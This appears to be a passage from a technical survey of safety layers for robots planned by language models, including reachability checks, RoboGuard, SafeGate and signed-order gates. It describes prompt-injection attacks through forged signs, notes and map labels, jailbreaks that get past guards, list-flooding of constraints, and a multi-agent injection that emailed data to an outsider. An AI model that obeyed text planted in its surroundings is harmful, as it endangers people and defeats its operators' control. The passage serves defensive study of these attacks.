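The idea of a recoverable state doesn't help either. Physics determines the last moment when a robot approaching a wall can brake, but a robot carrying medicine to the wrong station can turn round at any point along the corridor, so the error remains recoverable until somebody takes the medicine.

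## A motion check behind a language model, in the laboratory and on the road

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a small robot steered by GPT-4o, with a check much like a Simplex switch directly behind the model. GPT-4o proposes a few speeds and turns at a time, and a safety layer tests each proposal before the robot carries it out. Companies that make driving systems describe similar arrangements but publish much less about what theirs guarantee.

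### Testing a plan before the wheels turn

Hafez and colleagues used a simulated TurtleBot3 and a real JetRacer, which is a small model car. GPT-4o receives a text containing the robot's position and heading, its laser measurements and the distance to the goal. It returns a plan of three commands for the TurtleBot3 or five for the JetRacer, and each command sets a forward speed and a rate of turn. The loop works like this:

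1. GPT-4o proposes a plan.
2. If an obstacle is within a chosen distance, the safety layer computes a reachable set for each step of the plan, containing every state the robot could be in by then.
3. If none of these sets touches an obstacle, the plan passes. Otherwise, the layer adjusts the commands a little at a time to move the sets away from the obstacle, then repeats the test.
4. If it can't find a safe plan within one time step, the robot falls back on its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop.
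5. The robot carries out the first command of the safe plan, and the loop starts again.

Hafez and colleagues compute reachable sets from a recording of 600 steps of driving in an empty space, rather than from the machine's equations of motion, as engineers usually do. For each planned command, the software fits a simple linear model to the recording and measures how far the model's predictions are from the recorded motion. It widens the prediction by that error, by the sensor and motor noise, and by an allowance for situations that fall between the recorded ones.

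In a made-up example, each command lasts half a second and an obstacle stands 0.42 metres ahead of the robot's bumper. The starting position is uncertain by 2 centimetres either way, and each step adds another centimetre to that uncertainty. GPT-4o outputs two commands to move at 0.4 metres per second, then a command to stop.

| After command | Expected position | Reachable positions |
|---|---|---|
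| 1 | 0.20 m | 0.17 to 0.23 m |
| 2 | 0.40 m | 0.36 to 0.44 m |
| 3 (stop) | 0.40 m | 0.35 to 0.45 m |

The robot would probably stop just short of the obstacle, but the last two ranges overlap it, so the plan fails. If the layer lowers both speeds to 0.36 metres per second, the robot stops somewhere between 0.31 and 0.41 metres, and the plan passes.

The real software does this in several dimensions. Its overlap test produces a number that is above 1 only when the reachable set and the obstacle are separate. The software can calculate how this number changes with each command, and it uses the result to determine which way to adjust the speeds and turns.

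### Cost, assumptions and hostile prompts

Hafez and colleagues timed the reachability calculation for the TurtleBot3 on an ordinary computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. The robot had no collisions in any of these configurations.

| Steps in the plan | 3 obstacles | 5 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s |
| 5 | 0.10 s | 0.16 s |
| 10 | 0.16 s | 0.22 s |

GPT-4o was slower than the motion check, because OpenAI's usage limits allowed at most about one plan every 0.67 seconds. But two extra obstacles doubled the time needed to check a three-step plan, adding 0.02 seconds each. If each further obstacle added the same amount, 30 of them would add about 0.6 seconds, nearly the whole interval between plans.

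The JetRacer also reached its goal without hitting any of several obstacles. A ten-camera motion-capture system tracked its position, so the test shows little about how well the method would work with a car's own, less accurate sensors.

The safety proof relies on several assumptions:

- Obstacles stand still.
- The robot senses all of them immediately.
- It can brake to a complete stop within a fixed number of steps and then stay there.
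- It moves the same way everywhere, and the noise has a known limit.
- The recorded data are good enough to limit how sharply the robot's motion can change between recorded situations.

The first assumption fails in a hospital corridor when people walk through it. Hafez and colleagues point to existing methods for handling moving obstacles but don't include them.

The second assumption is also hard to meet. The simulated laser scanner measures every 5 degrees, so at one metre its beams are almost 9 centimetres apart, and a chair leg could fit between them. For a sensor with limited range, Hafez and colleagues suggest using the robot's top speed and braking distance to calculate how far ahead it must detect obstacles.

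The last assumption is hard to confirm from the recording. The software estimates the sharpest possible change from the recorded changes, but the robot may not have encountered the sharpest one. A recording made on a dry floor could also give reachable sets that are too small for a wet floor.

Hafez and colleagues did not test hostile prompts, but they found that GPT-4o was sensitive to wording, and some prompts made it fail to plan at all. They also had to set a minimum speed of 0.1 metres per second because the model otherwise tended to answer with zero.

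As with the drone's filter and Simplex, though, the theorem doesn't depend on the reason for a command. It should therefore also cover an injected order to drive into a wall, provided that the safety layer locates obstacles using the sensors and not the text. An order to drive to a different target would pass the test unchanged.

### Checks in commercial driving systems

Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads onboard software at the driverless taxi company Waymo, points out in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate. This is a reason to check a learned planner.

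Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that generates trajectories and a separate layer in the car that verifies them. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision.

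Waymo's layer differs from a classical fallback controller in two ways. Waymo calls it "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so it may be too complicated to verify mathematically. It may also share some errors with the planner, because the component that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. Waymo doesn't explain how heavily the validation relies on those signals. If a sign made that component misinterpret the scene, both the plan and the check could be wrong.

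NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software for self-driving cars, puts more emphasis on fixed rules. Its blog post from June 2026 describes safety functions, including automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, that are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result. A diagram from NVIDIA (2025) shows a learned driving model alongside a conventional planning system. After the safety guardrails, the car follows either the learned model's validated plan or a fallback plan, much as in Simplex.

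Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, uses a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which it calls foundational to its safety architecture for cars. The RSS rule for following another car uses a stopping-distance calculation similar to the one for the fallback controller, then subtracts the distance the car in front needs to stop.

### How words could reach the planner

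NVIDIA's open driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, accepts text by design. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) gives "turn left in 200m" as an example of a command that steers the planned trajectory. The model uses such text, camera pictures and the car's recent motion to plan the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes a larger model, released in August 2026, that also takes text.

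This text is supposed to come from the user or the navigation system, so an outsider would have to compromise one of those or put words in front of the cameras. Small lettering might not work, because the software shrinks each picture to 320 by 576 pixels before the model uses it, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026). A real car may run a different model, since NVIDIA suggests using Alpamayo to train smaller ones to run on board.

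In Waymo's system, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini interprets the camera images and gives the driving software "hints". For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane is clear, the model can prompt the car to take another route or turn around. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space, so other components handle the immediate driving.

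This separation should make it harder for a sign to cause a crash, but it offers less protection against misdirection. If a forged sign led the vision-language model to identify the road ahead as flooded, the car might turn around. The new route could obey every traffic law and physical limit, and nothing in Waymo's description of the validation layer suggests it would reject such a route. Neither Waymo article reports a test with forged signs, so this risk, though plausible, is unmeasured.

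Mobileye is developing a system with a similar separation. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describes a slower layer that interprets the context and adjusts how the car drives, but doesn't steer or brake. The existing planner still computes the trajectories. If the slower layer can read signs, the same concern about misdirection applies.

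### Published guarantees and other evidence

Of these checks, RSS comes closest to a published guarantee. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Intel and Mobileye Offer Formula to Prove Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* explains that RSS aims to keep a car within a formal definition of safe driving, using definitions of fault that industry and regulators agree on. A car that obeys the rules can still be in an accident, but should not be to blame for it.

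The guarantee also depends on accurate perception. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, Mobileye distinguishes four kinds of error and uses RSS for errors in planning, such as misjudging what another driver intends to do. If an injected instruction led the planner to request a lane change without enough room, RSS would forbid it, but it would not forbid a safe drive to the wrong address.

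NVIDIA's Halos Core operating system complies with the strictest level of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for dangerous faults in electronic systems. It isolates safety-critical functions from failures elsewhere, which is useful because a motion check has to keep working when the planner fails. But the certificate doesn't limit where a misled planner can take the car. Mobileye (2026) reports that the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended its safety management system, but that system covers how the company manages safety and doesn't limit how far a car can deviate either.

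After well over 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reports a serious-injury crash rate less than a tenth that of human drivers. This is strong evidence of safety in ordinary traffic, but not much evidence of resistance to attacks, because the rate could also be low if hardly anybody has put up a hostile sign.

In *When and How Severely*, NVIDIA engineers Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested one of the company's earlier Alpamayo models on 15,968 combinations of a driving clip and an attack. They measured when the model starts to fail and how badly. These measurements can help a company decide where the model is fit to drive. Like the success rates for printed signs, they cover only the attacks tested and don't rule out a worse one.

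### Do safe steps add up to a safe journey?

Even a perfect check on each plan might not be enough. In their February 2026 survey, *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues argue that safety is "not compositional" over time or between the layers of a robot. Actions that are each safe can add up to something dangerous. In one of their examples, a robot tightens the parts of an assembly in an order that seems valid at every step, but the stresses shift and leave the finished assembly weak.

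The objection holds for checks that cover only the immediate result. Suppose a robot moving at one metre per second needs half a metre to stop. A check that covers only the next tenth of a second will still approve full speed when the robot is 20 centimetres from a wall and can no longer avoid a crash.

Hafez and colleagues compared their method with a filter that looks one step ahead. That filter needed a distance of 0.5 metres from obstacles, while their method needed 0.1 metres, and the filter still sometimes failed to prevent collisions.

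An invariant safe set doesn't have this problem. Hafez and colleagues prove this for their robot by induction, using the same reasoning as the black-box version of Simplex. The robot starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another that ends in a stop, so it still has a safe plan after any number of steps.

The same argument covers some dangers that build up slowly, if the designer includes them in the state. Suppose a robot puts 4-kilogram boxes on a shelf that can hold 20 kilograms. Each placement looks as harmless as the last, but the sixth box breaks the shelf. If the state includes the total load and the safe set limits it to 20 kilograms, the filter allows five boxes and refuses the sixth. The assembly robot would need a state that includes the stresses, which are much harder to measure.

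Ma and colleagues observe that neither high-level reasoning nor low-level control usually enforces long-term conditions like these. Their objection therefore correctly describes how people build robots today, but it doesn't prove that safety can never compose.

Combining separate machines or layers requires more care. Suppose two robots, each with Hafez and colleagues' safety layer, face each other one metre apart. Each treats the other as a stationary obstacle and plans to move forward 0.6 metres and stop. Both plans pass the safety check, but the robots collide because each one's movement breaks the other's assumption. If the designer limits each robot to less than half the gap, both can move safely. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' proposal that all the layers share their assumptions and enforce common conditions.

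### A knife carried to the wrong person

Suppose a kitchen robot has orders to take a knife to the cook. It reads a forged note on the counter and follows the instruction to give the knife to the child at the table instead. The robot holds the knife with the blade down, moves slowly, goes round the chairs, stops at arm's length from the child and hands over the knife. Its position, speed and grip stay within their limits throughout.

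The induction argument held, and the robot stayed in its safe set at every step, but the definition of that set left out the actual danger. Ma and colleagues call this failure "formally safe execution of unsafe intent" and conclude that control-level safety can't correct a mistake in the goal.

A designer could add a condition that the robot must not release a knife within reach of anyone except the cook. The state would then have to include who is nearby and what the robot is holding. If the robot can measure both, the condition can be enforced step by step as well as a speed limit can, and the filter would block a command to open the gripper next to the child.

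But someone has to think in advance of this condition and of similar ones for bleach, hot oil and another patient's medicine. These conditions concern meaning more than motion, so some designers use a language model to help write them.

The robot also has to recognize the cook without relying on anything an attacker can write. A radio tag that is hard to copy might be enough. If the robot reads name badges with a camera, an attacker could get round the rule with a badge that has the cook's name on it.

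## Safety rules written by a second, shielded language model

RoboGuard, a safety layer that Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues described in 2025, uses a language model to write conditions like the one that would keep the kitchen robot from handing a knife to a child. The designer writes a few general rules, such as not harming people and not blocking exits. The model turns these into specific conditions for the robot's current surroundings, and conventional software enforces them.

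*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* distinguishes decision safety, which means that an action suits its context, from action safety, which covers physical limits. RoboGuard addresses decision safety by checking steps such as going to a room or inspecting an object, so the robot still needs a lower-level motion check to prevent collisions.

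### From general rules to temporal logic

The model that writes the constraints is separate from the planner. It receives only the designer's rules, a list of the robot's skills, and a map of nearby objects and regions. If the map shows a person in the hallway, the model may write a constraint against blocking the hallway. A hostile user's prompts can't remove this constraint, because they go only to the planner.

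The model writes its conclusions in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. It adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The most useful one here is G, which means "at every moment from now on". For example:

G (holding the knife → not touching a person)

The rule allows the robot to hold the knife or touch people, but not both at once.

Software converts each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a plan step by step and stores only the information needed to check the rule. Here it stores whether the robot is holding the knife. If a plan breaks a constraint, RoboGuard looks for a plan that satisfies all the constraints and changes the original as little as possible.

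Suppose an attacker has persuaded the planner to produce this plan:

| Proposed step | Holding the knife? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Walk to the counter | No | Allowed |
| 2. Pick up the knife | Yes | Allowed |
| 3. Walk to the child | Yes | Allowed |
| 4. Touch the child | Yes | Breaks the rule |
| 5. Walk to the sink | Yes | Allowed |
| 6. Put the knife in the sink | No | Allowed |

The smallest repair is to leave out step 4. Putting the knife down before touching the child would also satisfy the rule but would change more of the plan.

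In control terms, the automaton's memory becomes part of the robot's state, and the safe set contains every state in which no rule has been broken. If the rules only forbid things, the robot can always stay in this set by doing nothing. But rules can also use temporal logic's operator F, for "eventually", to require something to happen, and a robot that does nothing may break such a rule.

The repaired plan still has the robot carry a knife to a child, because the rule doesn't cover distance. If step 4 had been to put the knife on the table in front of the child, the plan would have passed unchanged.

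### Hostile users and hostile signs

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do what it would normally refuse. The robot carried out about 92% of the unsafe plans without RoboGuard and below 3% with it.

The attackers in these tests were users making hostile requests, not people putting up signs for the robot to read. In one respect, this made the tests harder for the defence than a typical sign attack, because a hostile user can try one prompt after another and watch what happens, while someone who puts up a sign may get only one attempt.

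But RoboGuard's shield works less well against signs. It keeps the user's prompt away from the model that writes the constraints, but that model still needs information about the surroundings, including any signs.

The repair step also relies on the proposed plan being worth preserving. If a forged notice has misled the planner, RoboGuard will keep as much of what the attacker wanted as the constraints allow. For example, it would not change a plan to take medicine safely to the wrong nurse station.

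### When the constraint itself is wrong

RoboGuard's theorem guarantees that the robot's plan satisfies the constraints the language model wrote, but not that those constraints were the right ones. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, found that this gap matters in practice. They retested RoboGuard alongside their own system, RuleGraph, on 70 harmful requests from RoboGuard's benchmark. A program called RoboPAIR reworded each request over several rounds to get past the planner's refusals. The researchers also wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which hide one harmful task among harmless ones.

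In an adaptive version of the first test, the attacker could see the guard's internal decisions after each attempt. For RoboGuard, this included the constraints, the reasoning behind them and the verdict on every action.

| Attacks that succeeded | No guard | RoboGuard | RuleGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 harmful requests | 98.57% | 5.71% | 0% |
| The same requests, adaptive attack | not tested | 10.00% | 0% |
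| 97 longer instructions | 100% | 9.28% | 0% |

The adaptive attack got 7 requests past RoboGuard instead of 4, a difference too small to show clearly how much the extra information helped. Replacing GPT-4o with a Gemini model in every component raised the ordinary rate to 10%.

Every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard did so because of a badly written constraint. In one case, the attacker wanted an oven left on with its door open. The model wrote a constraint forbidding the robot to switch the oven off, when it should have forbidden switching it on. The enforcement software enforced this constraint correctly, so it let the plan through.

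In another case, the attacker wanted the robot to remove a carbon monoxide detector from its power outlet and put it on a closet shelf. The model's rules prohibited switching the detector off but not moving it, and they required it to end up on the shelf, so a plan that left the detector alone would have broken them. Taheri and colleagues don't explain how the attacker's goal got into a rule written by a model that isn't supposed to receive the request. Coincidence seems unlikely, because the shelf is such a specific detail.

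A designer could use ordinary software to discard any constraint that requires an outcome, leaving only prohibitions. This would have removed the order to move the detector but not the oven rule, which is a prohibition. Forbidding a protective action can be as dangerous as requiring a harmful one.

RuleGraph makes a plan for each relevant rule, has a language model judge it, then merges the plans and judges the results again. The judge never sees the planner's explanation, so it can't be swayed by a persuasive one. This gives several chances to catch a mistake, but the rules are in plain English and language models decide whether a plan obeys them, so no theorem guarantees that the rules are enforced. None of the 70 attempted attacks succeeded, though the true success rate could still be about 4%. Taheri and colleagues don't claim that RuleGraph stops every attack.

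RoboGuard handled only 16.49% of the longer instructions correctly, compared with 83.51% for RuleGraph, because it tended to accept or reject a mixed instruction as a whole. Its failures more often reduced usefulness than safety.

### Text that arrives through the map

RoboGuard was built to guard planners such as *SPINE* (2024), which takes incomplete instructions and refines its tasks as the robot maps its surroundings. An attacker can introduce false information into that map. Nagaraja and colleagues note in their analysis of a ground robot that deceptive signs or altered terrain can make the perception software infer a false environment. Dorzhiev showed that text on objects and false laser readings can change what a robot's language model decides.

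How much of a sign reaches the model that writes the constraints depends on how the robot stores its map. If every object gets a label from a fixed list, such as "door", "knife" or "person", a sign can at most cause a wrong label. If the map stores free descriptions or the words on signs, a whole sentence could get through, such as "Staff have permission to block this exit today". The model, like the planner, would then have no reliable way to distinguish a description from an order.

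A false label can do harm even if it contains no instruction. Suppose an attacker puts a "Storage" sign on a fire door, and the map records a storage room behind it. Because the map shows no exit there, the model writes no constraint against blocking the door. The attacker then adds a second note instructing the planner to leave a trolley in front of the door, and the plan satisfies every constraint. Neither Taheri and colleagues nor the paper on SafeGate, a competing system, reports tests with hostile text in the map, so their results don't show how often this would work.

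The model can't serve its purpose without the map, but the designer can limit what the map can change. A building plan approved by staff could supply the list of exits, stairs and oxygen stores. The live map could then add hazards to this list but not remove any.

Some safety limits depend directly on labels, which makes it possible to calculate the damage. *CoSMO* (2026) divides the map into cells and requires a robot at position *x* to satisfy

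distance from *x* to the cell ≥ *D*(label of the cell)

for every cell it could reach in the next control step. *D* is a table of minimum distances for different kinds of object. The labels come from a vision-language model, and *CoSMO* warns that its raw output is too unreliable to support a safety guarantee.

In a made-up example, *D* is 1.5 metres for a person and 0.3 metres for a cardboard box. If writing on someone's jacket makes the map record a box, the robot may pass 0.3 metres away. No false label can bring it closer than the smallest distance in the table, provided a laser scanner still detects that something is there. The designer can tighten this limit on the harm from text by raising the smallest distance. A more cautious robot could use the largest distance required by any plausible label, much as the drone's filter allows for every plausible position, but it would have trouble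 getting past a stack of boxes.

### A fixed gate with a language model in front

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which relies more on rules that people wrote in advance. SafeGate checks a command before the planner receives it.

A language model looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangerous consequences. It considers the command by itself, then in its surroundings, then in light of what is known about the user. Software matches each hazard to a template written by people, which lists conditions that prevent it. A gate with fixed rules then makes one of three decisions:

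- It rejects the command if there is a severe hazard that no condition can prevent.
- It defers if a hazard has no template or if critical information is missing. For a command to bring hot coffee to the user's daughter, her age might be critical.
- Otherwise, it authorizes the command.

For an authorized command, the templates supply a safety contract that lists conditions that must always hold, conditions to check before particular actions, and conditions that require an immediate stop. SafeGate checks the plan against this contract in advance and monitors compliance during execution. After a violation, the monitor rejects all further actions.

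Obi and colleagues tested RoboGuard and SafeGate on 230 commands, 100 of them unsafe. SafeGate accepted none of the unsafe commands and 92.8% of the safe ones. RoboGuard accepted 39% of the unsafe commands and 74.7% of the safe ones. In 30 hazardous simulated household scenarios, RoboGuard accepted 28 commands and SafeGate none. Many of these hazards came from missing information, which RoboGuard cannot ask for, or from the state in which the robot would leave the room.

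GPT-4o with a custom safety prompt also accepted none of the unsafe commands, but it accepted only 51.8% of the safe ones. On this benchmark, SafeGate's extra components therefore made the robot more useful but not measurably safer.

The commands were unsafe or defective but weren't jailbreaks, which could affect SafeGate because its language model reads the command directly. The gate applies its rules consistently, but it relies on the model to rate the severity of each hazard. If an attacker's text described a knife as a plastic toy, the model might rate the hazard as low, and the rule for severe hazards wouldn't apply. RoboGuard's model is better protected from this attack because it never reads the command.

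Users can also add templates to SafeGate, which prompts them to write one when it finds a hazard that no template covers. This lets them adapt the robot to a new home, but a hostile user could write a template whose conditions prevent nothing, and SafeGate would then count the hazard as covered.

### Safe sets taken from speech and writing

Other designers let people change the safe set in ordinary language, because only the people present know which rug is expensive or where coffee has spilled. What an attacker could do with such instructions depends on what the system lets them change.

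Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, start with a forbidden area that contains the walls and other known obstacles. If someone tells the robot to avoid the area surrounded by caution tape, a vision-language model finds that area in the camera picture and the software adds it:

new forbidden area = old forbidden area ∪ area named by the speaker

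The software then recalculates the states from which the robot could no longer avoid the forbidden area, and a safety filter keeps the robot out of those states. This worked on a real robot for an area marked with caution tape. The recalculation took about 3 seconds in one simulation, so an instruction that came when the robot was already close to the area could be too late.

New instructions can only add to the forbidden area. A hostile speaker can't remove a wall from it, so the original protection against collisions stays in place whatever the speaker says. But the speaker can take away space the robot needs. Even honest speakers did this when they were vague. When told to avoid the "exercise station", the robot marked an area about four times too large. An attacker could also close every corridor except one and so choose the robot's route, though not its destination.

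In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) use a language model to translate each instruction into a form with fixed fields for the kind of constraint, the object, the distance to keep, and limits on speed and turning. A nurse's request to be quiet around a patient's bed might become a speed limit near the bed. The basic collision constraints apply whatever the form contains.

GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. In simulations with perfect sensor data, the robot obeyed the spoken constraints in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of constraint. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that errors in understanding or detection carry over into the safe set, and that overly broad constraints can leave the robot unable to move. Their filter samples possible movements over a short period, so it offers no formal guarantee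 that the robot will stay safe indefinitely.

A fixed form limits an attacker much as a fixed list of labels does, because it has no field for "ignore the walls". *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) gives the text more influence by training a single filter that takes camera images and a written constraint, such as "avoid the milk box", and learns which movements would violate that constraint.

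An experiment tested whether the filter followed the constraint's wording by steering a simulated robot arm towards one of two objects, only one of which the constraint named. The arm touched the named object in 26% of runs and the other object in 74%. The filter therefore responded to the text, so anyone who can replace "milk box" with "book" in the constraint can move much of the protection from the milk box to the book.

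The protection was incomplete even with the right wording. In the main version of this task, the filter reduced collisions with named objects from 76% to 46% when it relied on cameras. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter guarantees nothing. They also asked 11 vision-language models to judge from pictures whether a constraint had been broken. The most accurate overall recognized only 56.4% of the violations, so a model like that can't yet define the safe set by itself.

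### Who may change the rules

Even if outsiders can only add constraints, someone must be able to lift them when they no longer apply, for example after spilled coffee has been cleaned up. Permission to lift a constraint, like a change of destination, should come through a channel the attacker can't use.

An attacker could also target the list of constraints. Feng and colleagues cap the number of active constraints. If a new constraint replaces the oldest when the list is full, an attacker could push out a real warning about the stairs by adding enough trivial rules about chairs. If the robot instead refuses new constraints, those rules would block the next real warning. Reserving places on the list for authenticated staff would solve both problems. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes a simpler attack that this would not prevent, in which a false safety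 alert of a few words is enough to make a robot halt.

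## A delivery robot sent safely to the wrong room

Rules about knives or fire doors don't determine where a package should go. In the hospital example, a planner that treats the notice about Station 101's closure as true sends the medicine to Station 103 instead. The trip breaks no safety rule, but the operator never approved it.

Chepuri and Srivastava call this safety-compliant mission hijacking. Their defence, AuthGuard-R, is a gate that compares each action with an order the operator has digitally signed. It works alongside the safety check.

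### Safe traces and authorized traces

A trace is the full history of a trip: the starting state, the first action, the state it leads to, the next action, and so on. Chepuri and Srivastava define two properties of a trace with states *s*₀, *s*₁, … and actions *a*₁, *a*₂, …:

- The trace is safe if *S*(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ) = 1 for every action, where *S* is 1 if the safety rules allow that action in that state and 0 if they don't.
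- The trace is authorized if *a*ᵢ belongs to Π(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *t*ᵢ) for every action, where Π is the set of actions that the order permits in that state at time *t*ᵢ.

*S* depends on things like walls, people and braking distances, while Π depends on what the operator signed. A trip can therefore have either property without the other.

| Trip | Safe? | Authorized? |
|---|---|---|
| To Station 101, giving way to patients | Yes | Yes |
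| To Station 103, giving way to patients | Yes | No |
| To Station 101, running into a patient on the way | No | Yes |
| To Station 103, running into a patient on the way | No | No |

If the motors receive only actions that pass both tests, the whole trip is safe and authorized, by the same induction used for the motion check. But a robot that never leaves Desk A also passes both tests, so the tests don't guarantee that the medicine arrives.

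### A signed order and a gate

AuthGuard-R works like this:

1. Software turns the operator's request into a form. The form names the robot, the package, the permitted actions and regions, the destination, any limits on speed or force, and an expiry time, here 14:30. A language model may draft the form, but the operator has to confirm it. "Bring the package to the office" isn't specific enough until the operator says which package and which office.
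2. The operator signs the form with a secret key. Changing 101 to 103 afterwards would make the signature invalid.
3. The planner proposes an action. Software puts the action into a standard format and records where its values came from.
4. The gate checks the signature, the expiry time, the robot's identity, and whether the order is still active. It then checks the action against the form and rejects it if any field is outside the permitted range. Some actions, such as entering a restricted area, also need a supervisor's approval.
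5. A separate safety gate checks the action, and the motors receive it only if both gates accept.

The record of sources matters because each field of the order accepts changes only from certain sources.

| Source | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | Create or change ordinary fields of the order |
| Authorized supervisor | Approve exceptional or high-risk actions |
| Trusted state estimate | Update facts such as the robot's position |
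| Text seen by the camera, or speech nearby | Describe the surroundings |
| Planner | Propose actions |

A source label doesn't show whether a value is true. "Station 103" gets the label "camera" whether the notice is forged or genuine, and the camera isn't authorised to set the destination. The planner can still use the notice, for instance by asking the operator whether 101 is open.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, similarly describes the underlying failure as the model wrongly treating text from its surroundings as a command.

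### What the trials tested

Chepuri and Srivastava tried to mislead two small language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, in 240 trials. Half the trials used prepared texts, and in the other half a second model rewrote the text after seeing the planner's response. The table shows how often the planner followed the injected change.

| Planner | Prepared texts | Rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|
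| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

The gate rejected all 109 of these unauthorized actions. The trials covered six kinds of change, and a planner's resistance to one kind was a poor predictor of its resistance to the others. Claude adopted a substituted goal in 1 of 20 trials but a substituted object in 17 of 20, so a robot using it might go to the right station with the wrong package.

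In a separate test, the researchers wrote 11 unauthorized actions that were physically harmless. A safety gate alone let all 11 through. With AuthGuard-R added, the system blocked all 11 and still accepted seven legitimate actions.

The gate compares fields directly, so more persuasive text wouldn't get past it. It is more likely to fail because the form is wrong, which happened once during development. The robot was supposed to return to base only if a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but the researchers had left this condition out of the form, so the gate accepted the planner's proposal to return to base. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

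The trials used only symbolic actions, so no robot moved, even in simulation. Chepuri and Srivastava leave tests in a simulator and with ROS 2, widely used robot software, to future work. The trials also included only seven legitimate actions, too few to show how often the gate would obstruct a hospital's ordinary deliveries.

The proofs assume that the robot's position estimate is correct. If the robot is at Station 103 but its estimate puts it at 101, the gate will approve the handover. The proofs also assume that the operator signed the right order and that the software correctly translates the planner's output into the standard format.

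### Source labels in software agents

Source tracking has a precedent in software agents, which read emails and web pages and can send messages or make payments. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels data as trusted or untrusted and keeps those labels attached as the agent uses the data. Before any consequential action, such as sending an email to an outside address, a program with fixed rules checks the labels. If an untrusted email has influenced the agent's decision, the program can block the action, however convincing the email was.

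With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark for such agents. Some attacks succeeded when the researchers switched the rule checks off, so the labels are useful only if something enforces them.

Labels can also get lost when one agent passes text to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own protection against injected instructions. They hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent read the database, a second summarized the result, and the third received the summary as part of its orders. The third agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent's protection worked as designed, but the hidden text had become part of a trusted order by the time it reached the third agent.

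Their remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In a larger benchmark, this reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%, compared with 0.2% when the agents had only individual protection and 12.9% when they had none.

A hospital could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the robot reports the notice to a dispatch program, which automatically writes and signs a new order for Station 103. The gate will accept the order because the signature is valid. The dispatch program therefore has to keep the "camera" label on the notice and must not sign a new destination whose only source is the camera.

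### How far the robot can go astray

The gate rejects a wrong destination, but a misled planner might still send the robot wandering along corridors that the order permits. An expiry time of 14:30 could leave it hours to do so. A shorter permission limits the distance, which can't exceed the robot's top speed multiplied by the permission's duration. Chepuri and Srivastava don't specify a renewal interval.

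Suppose the robot may move for 60 seconds at a time, after which it must stop unless a trusted component confirms that it is still on its way to Station 101. Its top speed *v* is 1.5 metres per second. The worst case is that the planner is misled just after a renewal and drives directly away from the route at full speed for the whole interval *T*:

distance astray ≤ *v* × *T* = 1.5 × 60 = 90 metres

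Braking adds about 1.1 metres if the robot slows by 1 metre per second every second. The 90 metres is the distance from the last confirmed position, so if the robot should have spent that minute driving the other way, it could end up 180 metres from where the operator expects it.

The permitted region can lower the limit. If *R* is the distance from the last confirmed position to the furthest point of that region, then

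distance astray ≤ the smaller of *v* × *T* and *R*

In a ward where the furthest permitted point is 40 metres away, the robot can go at most 40 metres astray.

Shorter intervals also help, and faster vehicles need them.

| Renewal interval | Robot at 1.5 m/s | Car at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 15 m | 150 m |
| 60 s | 90 m | 900 m |
| 300 s | 450 m | 4.5 km |

The drawback is that a lost connection stops the machine sooner. With a 10-second interval, a robot that loses its radio link for 20 seconds in a lift will stop there.

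This limit holds only if the planner can't override the speed limit or the cut-off, and the robot's position data is trustworthy. Each renewal must also check the robot's progress against the signed order. If it confirms only that the software is still running, the robot can travel another 90 metres per renewal, or 5.4 kilometres in an hour.

Like a detour budget, the limit is too loose to prevent delivery to a neighbouring station. The handover therefore needs its own check, such as a compartment that unlocks only at the authorized station. A wrong turn would then only delay the medicine.

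### Orders from strangers

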